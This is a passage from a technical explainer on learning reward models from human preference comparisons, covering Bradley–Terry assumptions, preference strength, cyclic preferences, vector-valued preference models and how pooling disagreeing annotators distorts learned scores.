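Accuracy on pairs depends only on which response is ranked higher, so some of the extra accuracy probably came from the judges' knowledge of which responses were good. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to a reward model that predicts a distribution of ratings. The labels tie the ratings to an absolute scale, but they changed average accuracy on four benchmarks by only −0.3 to +0.7 points, depending on model size.

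### Close calls and hard comparisons

A choice rate near 50% may mean that two responses are about equally good, or that people can't tell which is better. For example, if one of two long proofs contains a subtle error that makes it worthless, annotators who miss the error will choose almost at random.

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, describes a family of models that represent this by dividing the utility gap by the difficulty of the particular comparison:

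P(x beats y) = F((u_x − u_y) / c(x, y))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difficulty c is the same for every pair. If c can vary freely between pairs, a 73.1% choice rate fits a score gap of 1 with c = 1 or a gap of 10 with c = 10, so the rate identifies only which option is preferred. Si notes that binary choices can't uniquely identify difficulty without further assumptions.

Several pairs together can sometimes show which comparison is harder. In an experiment on snacks that Si reanalyses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58%, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61%. If everyone shares one scale, KitKat leads Fruit Snacks by at least as much as it leads M&M's, so the comparison with Fruit Snacks must have been harder for people to choose KitKat less often there. The percentages don't show how much harder it was. They could also arise without any difference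 in difficulty if groups of people have different tastes.

Economists can infer more about the size of a preference by assuming a formula for how difficult comparisons are. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) uses a formula in which the ease of a comparison depends on the difference in value divided by a measure of how dissimilar the options' features are. For the same difference in quality, two drafts that differ in one sentence would then be easier to compare than two drafts with different structures. The estimated sizes depend on the measure of dissimilarity.

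Asking annotators how sure they are is not a reliable way to measure how large a preference is. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the randomness of people's choices, their confidence, and how well they understand the options are in general unrelated measures of difficulty, and agree only under extra conditions.

### When the order is enough

For some purposes the size of a preference doesn't matter. A developer who samples several responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one needs only the correct order. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, call this requirement order consistency. If r is the true score and r̂ the learned one, then for any two responses

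(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

A learned score that meets this condition ranks responses in the same order as the true score, but the gaps between scores can be any size. Sun and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry model is one option among several, and propose replacing it with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won. They assume only that annotators are more likely to get the order right when the true gap is larger, and don't need a particular link function.

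Knowing the order in which someone ranks outcomes is not enough to choose between actions whose results are uncertain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11, the risky action is better, with an average of +0.5. If the win is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. People who compare the outcomes without error will rank them as win, safe, loss in both cases, so their comparisons can't show which action is better.

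Noise in people's choices helps identify the size of a preference, because people make fewer mistakes when the preference is larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model with τ at 1, people would mistakenly choose the safe outcome over a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a win of 11 about once in 60,000. These rates identify the size of the win, but estimating it this way would take too many comparisons to be practical.

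Knox and colleagues trace the difficulty to what the score is assumed to measure. Most researchers who work with clips of behaviour assume that people compare return, the total reward earned during the clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, which is how far each action fell short of the best action available at that moment. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high return but also some regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision. If people choose by regret and make no errors, their choices do reveal the better action in the example. When the win is worth 11, both outcomes of the risky action have zero regret, so people prefer either one to the safe action. When it is worth 9, they prefer the safe action to both.

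With unlimited data, regret-based choices provably determine which ways of behaving are best, but the proof does not show that they determine the size of the rewards. It also assumes that people know what the best action was, which is hard for an annotator working outside their own field. In a delivery game on a grid, regret predicted people's actual choices better than return did. The regret and return models make the same predictions when both clips start in the same situation, have predictable results and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions if the conversation ends there, but answers in the middle of a long conversation do not.

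### Scale and the KL penalty

The result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on how far apart the scores are, not just on their order. In the earlier example with the uneven start and β at 1, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give B a final probability of 17.2%. Scores of 2, 0.2 and 0 are in the same order but give B only 8.5%.

The scale of the scores also affects the penalised solution, but only through the ratio score/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. In the example, doubling the scores with β at 1 gives the same probabilities as the β = 0.5 column of the earlier table, and the KL divergence from the starting model rises from 0.17 to 1.20. A value of β therefore has meaning only relative to the unit of the scores, which under the standard model is the annotators' noise.

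In DPO, if β is 1 and training reaches the optimum, the careful team's choices multiply the odds of A against B by 2.72, and the hurried team's choices multiply them by 1.65. The hurried team's carelessness shifts the trained model less toward A, even though both teams care equally about the difference.

Kallus makes the same point algebraically. When the link function is unknown, β can be absorbed into it, because stretching the curve and changing β have the same effect on the choice probabilities. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the amount of KL divergence and letting β adjust. Doubling the scores then doubles β and leaves the trained model unchanged, though the ratios between the score gaps still have to be right.

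### Measuring strength directly

Developers can instead collect information about the strength of each preference along with the choices. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that they need this information whenever training improves some answers at the expense of others. Suppose one version of a model corrects a dangerous medical error, and another improves the wording of two other answers. The second version wins on two prompts out of three. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each wording change is worth 0.2, the first version is far better.

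Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from labels that record only which answer is better. The proof takes two possible sets of values that agree on the better answer to every prompt but weigh the prompts differently. Both produce the same dataset, so any method must choose the same model for both, and that model is wrong for one of them. The theorem assumes that the labels have no noise. With noisy choices, how often each answer is chosen could indicate the size of some preferences, but Whitfill and Slocum doubt that these sizes would be right. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and the same is true of dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements about the same gap.

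The researchers therefore asked people how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. In one test, labelers also said which of two models they preferred overall when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the payments favored the labeler's choice in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In ordinary training on real data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When comparisons were weighted by the stated payment, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. DPO did better on questions of style. The payments were hypothetical, and using them as a common scale assumes that a dollar is worth the same on every prompt.

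Response time is easy to record, and may indicate how strong a preference is because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one of them. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) reports that adding response times improved predictions in an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards. But a choice may also be slow because the person reads slowly or the text is long.

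*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing response times only within groups, such as the choices of a single annotator. It sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy entry with a fixed gap of zero at the end. The reward model learns to reproduce this ranking using each comparison's gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The probability that a comparison comes next is exp(gap) divided by the sum of exp(gap) over all the entries not yet placed. The observed ranking is likely only if the chosen response outscores the rejected one in every pair and faster choices have larger gaps. For a group with one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

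This method uses only the order of the response times, so it doesn't need a formula for converting time into the size of a preference gap. In simulations with known scores, it matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. A method that assumed a fixed formula did worse than Bradley–Terry when the simulated annotators worked at different speeds.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on real response times from MultiPref, which has four annotations for each comparison, and ranking by time performed poorly. Annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have obscured any link between response time and preference strength. Ranking by whether annotators called their preference "clear" or "slight" improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by how many of the four annotators agreed improved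 it by 3.0 points.

Agreement among annotators is a coarse choice rate, and choice rates are what the Bradley–Terry model uses to infer gaps when a pair has many labels. The gain shows that a single majority label loses useful information, but agreement can't separate the strength of a preference from the ease of the comparison any better than other choice rates can. For example, all four annotators would probably agree about both the spelling mistake and the medical error.

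## What is learned when preferences run in a circle?

The size of a preference gap means something only if the responses have scores. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, such as annotators preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. A reward model trained on these comparisons will still score each response.

### Testing whether scores exist

Researchers who study choice distinguish weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of how roundworms choose between odours, gives the usual definitions. If people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, each condition sets a minimum for how often they choose A over C.

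| Condition | A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak | at least 50% |
| Moderate | at least 60%, the lower of the two rates |
| Strong | at least 70%, the higher of the two rates |
| Bradley–Terry model | exactly 77.8% |

The Bradley–Terry model is the strictest because it multiplies the odds (1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5). Fang and colleagues point out that strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever the choice probability is a fixed increasing function of the score difference alone. Thurstone's Case V meets this condition. Case III, where some responses are noisier than others, can violate strong transitivity but not weak transitivity.

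If A were chosen over C 75% of the time, the rates would satisfy all three conditions, but no Bradley–Terry scores could produce them. The exact test uses the cycle sum, the total of the log-odds around a loop of comparisons. In the running example, A against B contributes 1, B against C contributes 1, and C against A contributes −2, so the cycle sum is zero. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that if the comparisons connect all the responses and no choice rate is 0% or 100%, Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when every loop has a cycle sum of zero.

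If annotators have compared every pair, checking the loops of three items is enough. If some pairs are missing, longer loops need checking too. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with six items in which every loop of three is consistent but the loop through all six is not.

Most preference datasets don't allow the test at all. A prompt with two responses has one comparison and no loop, so some pair of scores will fit any choice rate. (Features that responses share can still bring comparisons from different prompts into conflict.)

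### What the fit does with a cycle

When A beats B two times in three, and B beats C and C beats A at the same rate, each pair has odds of 2 and log-odds of log 2, or about 0.69. The cycle sum is then 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins must match its actual share. A wins two-thirds of its comparisons with B and one-third of those with C, so it wins half overall, as do B and C. Equal scores predict 50% for every pair, which matches all three shares.

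The loss is then 0.693, the same as if the annotators had chosen at random. Predicting the true rates would lower it to 0.637. DPO uses the same loss, so at its optimum, training leaves the relative probabilities of the three responses unchanged.

The outcome also depends on which pairs the annotators see. If nobody compares A with C, the data contain no loop, and scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0 fit the remaining comparisons perfectly. The model then predicts that people would choose A over C 80% of the time, when they would actually choose C two times in three.

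### The nearest distribution that has scores

Pukdee and colleagues work out what happens in general. They start from what a set of comparisons encodes whether or not scores exist: for each prompt and pair of responses, the probability that each one is the winner. They call this the conditional preference distribution. If P(y, y′) is the share of a prompt's data in which y wins and y′ loses, then

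probability that y beats y′ = P(y, y′) / (P(y, y′) + P(y′, y))

Bradley–Terry scores can represent this distribution exactly when every response has a positive number h such that

P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

The score is the logarithm of h. In the two-in-three cycle, the left side is 2 at every step, so the left sides multiply to 8 around the loop. The right sides must multiply to 1 because every h cancels. Taking logarithms gives the cycle-sum test, since the left sides then sum to 3 log 2 and the right sides to 0.

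Developers can guarantee that scores exist by drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently for each prompt, for instance from a good generator and a bad one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one. Conversely, any distribution that has scores could have come from such a procedure. Pukdee and colleagues warn that this model of preferences may not suit datasets in which the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one, since the two are then far from independent.

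They also prove that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Training therefore finds the KL projection, which is the distribution closest to the true one among those that scores can produce. For the two-in-three cycle, the projection is 50% for every pair, and the remaining divergence is about 0.057 per comparison.

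To check this, Pukdee and colleagues simulated comparisons among 16 items whose true scores came from a small neural network. One dataset followed the Bradley–Terry model. The other used the same scores but added small loops, making A slightly more likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Each item in such a loop gains as many wins as it loses, so the projection has the same scores as before.

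| Comparisons | Score error, no loops | Score error, loops | Probability error, no loops | Probability error, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

With more data, the model recovered the scores about equally well in both cases. Its predicted choice probabilities stayed much further from the truth when the data contained loops, and more data could not remove all of that error. Both datasets lead to the same scores, so someone who has only the reward model can't tell which kind of preferences produced it.

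### Can one person's preferences be circular?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce cycles in individual people's preferences. He used a chain of five gambles, from gamble a, a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, to gamble e, an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step raised the chance of winning by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to notice the larger difference between a and e and choose e.

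Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They judged every pair 20 times over five weeks. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. The cycle sum for that loop is 7.7. Statistical tests rejected weak stochastic transitivity for five of the eight. Afterwards the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive. Because of the screening, the experiment gives little evidence of how common such cycles are, which Tversky did not set out to measure.

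*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that a cycle in someone's choice rates doesn't show that the person has circular preferences. Its example is a dissertation adviser who meets a student three times a week and chooses between two places each time. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching that day, which ranks the places A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. She follows a consistent ranking each day, and the three rankings together produce the cycle.

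If every choice comes from some consistent ranking, the choice rates must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1, so they pass. A cycle at 70% would fail, and so would rates of 90%, 90% and 70%, even though these satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, and found violations about as often as expected by chance alone.

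Whether people's preferences really run in a circle isn't settled. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objects to the assumption that people draw a fresh ranking for every choice, and prefers a model in which they have one true set of preferences within each block of trials. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries to provoke cycles and found that a cycle can be the most common pattern. Their designs build on a paradox that can be shown with three lotteries, each with three equally likely payouts: A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. A pays more than B five times in nine, as does B against C, and C against A. Anyone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

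This dispute matters less for reward modelling than it might seem. The adviser's preferences are consistent on any given day, but her choice rates have a cycle sum of 2.08, so a single Bradley–Terry score can't represent those rates.

### Cycles made by pooling people

Three annotators could produce the same cycle as the adviser's three days. If they rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. The pooled data contain a cycle even though no annotator's preferences are circular.

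Pooled choice rates can't distinguish three groups that disagree from people whose own rankings vary or whose preferences really are circular. Telling them apart takes repeated judgments from the same person, and annotators usually judge a pair once. The difference matters to a developer, who could give each of three groups the response it likes best but couldn't do the same for a person whose preferences are circular. (The same ambiguity affects language models' own choices, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows, though *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds fewer cycles in more capable models.)

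Some of the best data on the question come from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from two language models. Each item scored is a whole model, so the votes mix many prompts as well as many people. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) fitted Bradley–Terry and Thurstone scores to half of the votes and measured how far the predictions were from the other half. They repeated this over many random splits and used simulated data to set the threshold for a bad fit. With only a few models, about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold. With 21 models, about 60% did, though a group of nine still fitted well. Circular preferences may not be the only reason, because the test kept the two display orders of each pair separate, so a tendency to favour the answer shown first would also count as a bad fit.

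### Cycles from uneven attention

Annotators can also produce a cycle even when a single consistent score underlies their judgments. Suppose a response's true value is three times its accuracy plus its style.

| Response | Accuracy | Style | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Z | 4 | 2 | 14 |

An annotator who overlooks accuracy differences of 1 will choose X over Y and Y over Z based on style. The accuracy difference between X and Z is 2, which is large enough to notice, so the annotator chooses Z over X. The ratings and the rule come from Tversky, who applied them to job applicants' intelligence and experience.

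Xing proposes a more general model:

log-odds = default + attention × true score gap

Attention is the inverse of the difficulty in Si's model, and the default covers influences such as response order. If attention varies between pairs, the cycle sums are usually not zero.

In one of Xing's examples, A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose attention is 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C. People then choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. Most choices favor the better response in each pair, but the cycle sum is 2. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first. The fit has to match each response's total wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times and B about 128, because B beats C so often.

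More labels of the same kind would not correct the ranking. In Si's model, a choice rate identifies which response is better, but Xing proves that if the defaults are also unknown, any set of true scores can produce any choice rates.

Some evidence suggests that attention, or something like it, varies a lot between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds of a correct choice was six times as large for some people as for others. If different annotators judge different pairs, this variation between people becomes variation between pairs. However, judging angles is not a matter of preference, so the size of the effect could be quite different in text comparisons.

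### Separating the cycle from the scores

Jiang and colleagues' method, often called HodgeRank, splits the observed log-odds into two parts. The first part is the gaps between scores, which are fitted to the log-odds by least squares. The remainder is the cyclic part. For Xing's example, with all pairs weighted equally, the split is as follows.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
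|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The score part gives A 1.07, B 1.33 and C 0, close to the Bradley–Terry fit. The cyclic part is a third of the cycle sum at each step. Because the squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the log-odds, the method gives the share of the data that is cyclic. That share is 31% here and 100% for the two-in-three cycle.

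Jiang and colleagues divide the cyclic part further into inconsistencies within triangles and inconsistencies that appear only in longer loops. If most of the inconsistencies are within triangles, a coarse ranking may still be reliable. In their example, people disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly everyone prefers the second group to the first.

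Once the analyst has chosen weights for the pairs, the choice rates identify both parts, and the calculation takes little compute. But HodgeRank needs several labels for each pair to estimate the log-odds, and it doesn't apply to new responses. It also can't show whether a cycle comes from individuals, from pooling or from uneven attention.

Xing applied the split to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, after leaving out ties and rarely compared pairs. The cyclic share was 4.2%, while votes simulated without true cycles averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% only one time in twenty. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the evidence weakened (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The excess is also small in practical terms, since the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after a rough correction for noise. Cycles among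 responses to a single prompt could be more or less common, since averaging over prompts can both create and hide cycles.

### Vectors in place of scores

A reward model that is to predict cycles for new responses has to give each response more than one number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector with an even number of entries. With two entries, the log-odds of a response (a₁, a₂) against a response (b₁, b₂) are

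a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The formula is skew-symmetric: swapping the responses flips the sign, as it should. If the second entry is always 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The formula can also represent a cycle. If A, B and C lie on a circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the log-odds at each step are the squared radius times the sine of 120 degrees. A squared radius of 0.80 makes all three log-odds equal to log 2.

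Two entries aren't always enough. On the circle, a response beats everything up to half a turn ahead of it. Three responses that form a cycle never fit into one half of the circle, so a fourth response can't beat all three from any position. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested the two-entry model on data of this kind, and it failed to learn the cycle. The paper's own model handles the case by combining an ordinary score with a separate cyclic part. Zhang and colleagues solve the problem by using more pairs of entries and adding up their contributions, with weights that depend on the prompt. They prove that 2n entries are enough to represent any log-odds among n responses.

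The network reads each response once, so ten responses take only ten passes. A network that reads two responses together and predicts the winner can also represent cycles, but it would need at least 45 passes to compare every pair among all ten. That network's prediction may also change with the order of the responses.

The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the choices correctly on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback's ratings of qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted 50% to 63%. Bradley–Terry models could reach at most 67%, because any set of scores gets at least one comparison wrong in each loop of three. Since the cycles were artificial, the results show that the vectors can represent cycles but not that annotators produce them.

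The model also raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter network and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench has one preferred and one rejected response per prompt, so it contains no cycles to capture. The gain probably comes from the extra flexibility of the vectors.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs of entries may come to stand for qualities such as helpfulness or correctness. Comparisons can't establish that, because they can identify the log-odds between responses but not the individual entries of the vectors. Rotating all the responses on the circle by the same angle leaves every log-odds unchanged, just as adding a constant to every score does in the Bradley–Terry model.

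### Training without a single score

Without scores, a language model no longer has an obvious quantity to maximise. Several methods treat training as a game between two models, each trained to produce the response people prefer. The aim is to find a model that wins at least half the time against any opponent.

In the two-in-three cycle, this model writes A, B and C a third of the time each. A model that always wrote A would lose to one that always wrote C. In Xing's attention example, the solution is to always write A, because A beats each of the others 60% of the time. This is the right answer, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit ranked B first. But the game doesn't correct for annotators' mistakes. If annotators produce the cycle among X, Y and Z by overlooking small differences in accuracy, the solution is to write all three equally often, although Z is the most valuable.

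The solution can also depend on how the game counts a win. Suppose people choose A over B and B over C 60% of the time each, and C over A 90% of the time. If the models compete on win rates, the solution is to write B 67% of the time. If they compete on log-odds, it is to write B 73% of the time. So the assumed curve between log-odds and choice rates can affect what the model learns, even when responses aren't assigned scores.

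In each round of General Preference Optimization, Zhang and colleagues' training method, the language model writes several responses to a prompt. The preference model compares them with one another, and training raises the probability of responses with high average log-odds of being preferred. When preferences form a cycle, a model that mostly writes A can learn to write C, then B, then A again. The method's convergence guarantee therefore applies to the average of the models from all the rounds, not to the last one. Generating and comparing new responses in every round takes more computation than a single run of DPO on a fixed dataset.

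Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds and had GPT-4-turbo judge its answers against a fixed set of reference answers. The win rate was 41.5% when an 8-billion-parameter General Preference Model supplied the scores, compared with 38.6% for a Bradley–Terry model. But the answers were much longer, averaging 3,249 tokens instead of 1,969. After correction for length, the General Preference Model did slightly worse, with 39.0% against 40.4%, and it also did worse after three rounds in the other three settings they tried. Its higher raw win rates may therefore come more from longer answers than from a better account of people's preferences.

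## Can pooled comparisons show how people differ?

Pooling labels from people who disagree can produce a cycle, but often the disagreement can't be detected in the pooled labels. For example, a 50/50 split between responses A and B could mean that every annotator is unsure and might choose differently on another day. It could also mean that half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or that nobody has a preference and people pick at random because the form makes them choose.

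In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) match each explanation for annotator disagreement to a different response. A developer should average out the noise if annotators are unsure, personalise the model if they are firmly split, and ask further questions or abstain if they have no preference. Anonymous labels can't show which response is right, however many the developer collects.

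### What one choice rate leaves open

Saravanan and colleagues score a preference for A as +1, a preference for B as −1 and no preference as 0. For a given pair, each annotator's scores have a long-run average, m. The average of m over all annotators, μ, measures which response people favour overall. The variance of m between annotators, τ, measures lasting disagreement. The share of judgments in which the annotator has no preference is α.

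If people without a preference choose by tossing a fair coin, A's share of the labels is (1 + μ)/2. The choice rate therefore identifies μ. The theorem says that τ and α can take any values that satisfy

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The first condition holds because judgments without a preference add nothing to μ. The second holds because the average of m² is at most 1 − α, and τ is the average of m² minus μ². When the choice rate is 50%, μ is 0, and the three explanations are at the corners of the permitted region.

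| Explanation | τ | α | How often one annotator's two labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| People are firmly split | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Lopsided choice rates are ambiguous too. In the running example, annotators choose A over B 73.1% of the time, so μ is 0.462. Everyone might share the same mild preference for A and choose with some noise. Or 73.1% of annotators might always choose A and the rest always B, which would make τ 0.787. Or 46.2% might always prefer A while nobody prefers B and the other 53.8% have no preference.

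People without a preference may not choose as if flipping a fair coin. If they tend to pick the first answer, the choice rate doesn't identify μ either.

### Asking twice and allowing abstention

Asking the same annotator about the same pair twice identifies τ. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two labels, each +1 or −1. For a given annotator, each label averages m. If the two are independent apart from the annotator's stable preference, their product averages m². Averaging over annotators gives

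E[Y₁Y₂] = E[m²] = μ² + τ

where E stands for the average. Each label averages μ over the whole population, so subtracting μ² leaves the covariance of the two labels:

τ = E[Y₁Y₂] − μ² = Cov(Y₁, Y₂)

τ is therefore twice the difference between how often two annotators disagree and how often an annotator contradicts their own earlier answer. At a choice rate of 73.1%, two annotators disagree 39.3% of the time. If annotators contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 2 × (0.393 − 0.20), or about 0.39. This estimate will be too high if annotators remember their first answers and repeat them.

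Repeating a comparison can't separate annotators who are unsure from those who have no preference, since both give the same answer twice only half the time. An option to abstain identifies α directly as the share of annotators who use it. But abstentions alone can't separate unsure annotators from those with firm but opposing preferences, so a developer needs both repeated comparisons and abstentions to identify all three quantities.

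Saravanan and colleagues checked this in simulations with 512 ordinary labels per pair. A rule that used only those labels picked the right reaction about as often as chance would. A rule that also used repeats and abstentions could reliably tell the three cases apart. With only a few labels per pair, a developer would have to combine evidence from many pairs. The quantities are also ambiguous. A high τ may mean that people have different values or just that they read the instructions differently, and people may abstain because the responses are equally good or because they can't compare them.

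### When a minority cares more

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A by 2 units and 40% prefer B by 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 88.1% of the time and the second 0.2% of the time. Together they choose A 53% of the time, so a reward model fitted to their pooled labels scores A 0.12 higher than B. But the average of the annotators' own scores favours B by 1.2 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2).

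The sigmoid curve is nearly flat at the ends, so once someone almost always picks B, preferring B more strongly hardly changes their choices. If the minority preferred B by 60 instead of 6, A's share would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, but B's lead in the average score would grow to 22.8.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

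More labels would not help, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.12 would also choose A 53% of the time, and its average preference favours A. Any method that uses only the labels therefore gets one of the two populations wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a result of this kind for people who choose without error. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends it to any continuous link function, including Bradley–Terry.

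Pooled comparisons also cannot identify the variance of people's score gaps, which is about 15.4 in the divided population and 0 in the uniform one, although their labels look the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that no M-estimator, a method that minimises an average loss over the data, can recover this variance from anonymous data. M-estimators include most practical ways of training a model.

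Whether the average score is the right target is a separate question. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is, because only weighted sums of people's scores give a ranking that doesn't change with arbitrary choices such as each person's zero point. But adding up Bradley–Terry scores gives careful annotators more weight than careless ones whose preferences are just as strong, because each person's scores are measured in units of their own noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also say that giving extra weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

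### What pooled scores rank

With only two responses, the pooled score favours the one annotators choose more often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more responses, pooled Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, provided annotators compare all pairs equally often. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other responses, and ranking by it is equivalent to using the voting rule of the same name. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit scores also rank responses this way.

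The Borda count can favour a compromise that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size score summaries of different lengths.

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average score | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda count, because two of the three groups mildly prefer it to each alternative.

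The ranking also depends on which responses the developer chooses to compare. In another of their examples, two equally large groups score three responses. One group gives them 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, and the Borda count also puts it on top if the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives. At 4%, the Borda count puts the first response on top, even with unlimited data.

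To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated the scores of different political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. They converted survey answers into scores using an assumed choice model, so the figures for comparisons of chatbot responses could be quite different.

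Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled scores rank responses by their average scores if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Thurstone's Case V meets this condition. The condition fails when some responses divide people more than other responses do.

Different labelling instructions can have the same effect as different people. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness, but the reward model isn't given the criterion used for each pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts. The figure was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1%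 for one trained on both.

They then trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. In the version that assumes normal distributions, differences between responses accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. Another version, which compared responses by the bottom 1% of their score distributions, scored the harmful answer higher for 13.4% of the jailbreaks.

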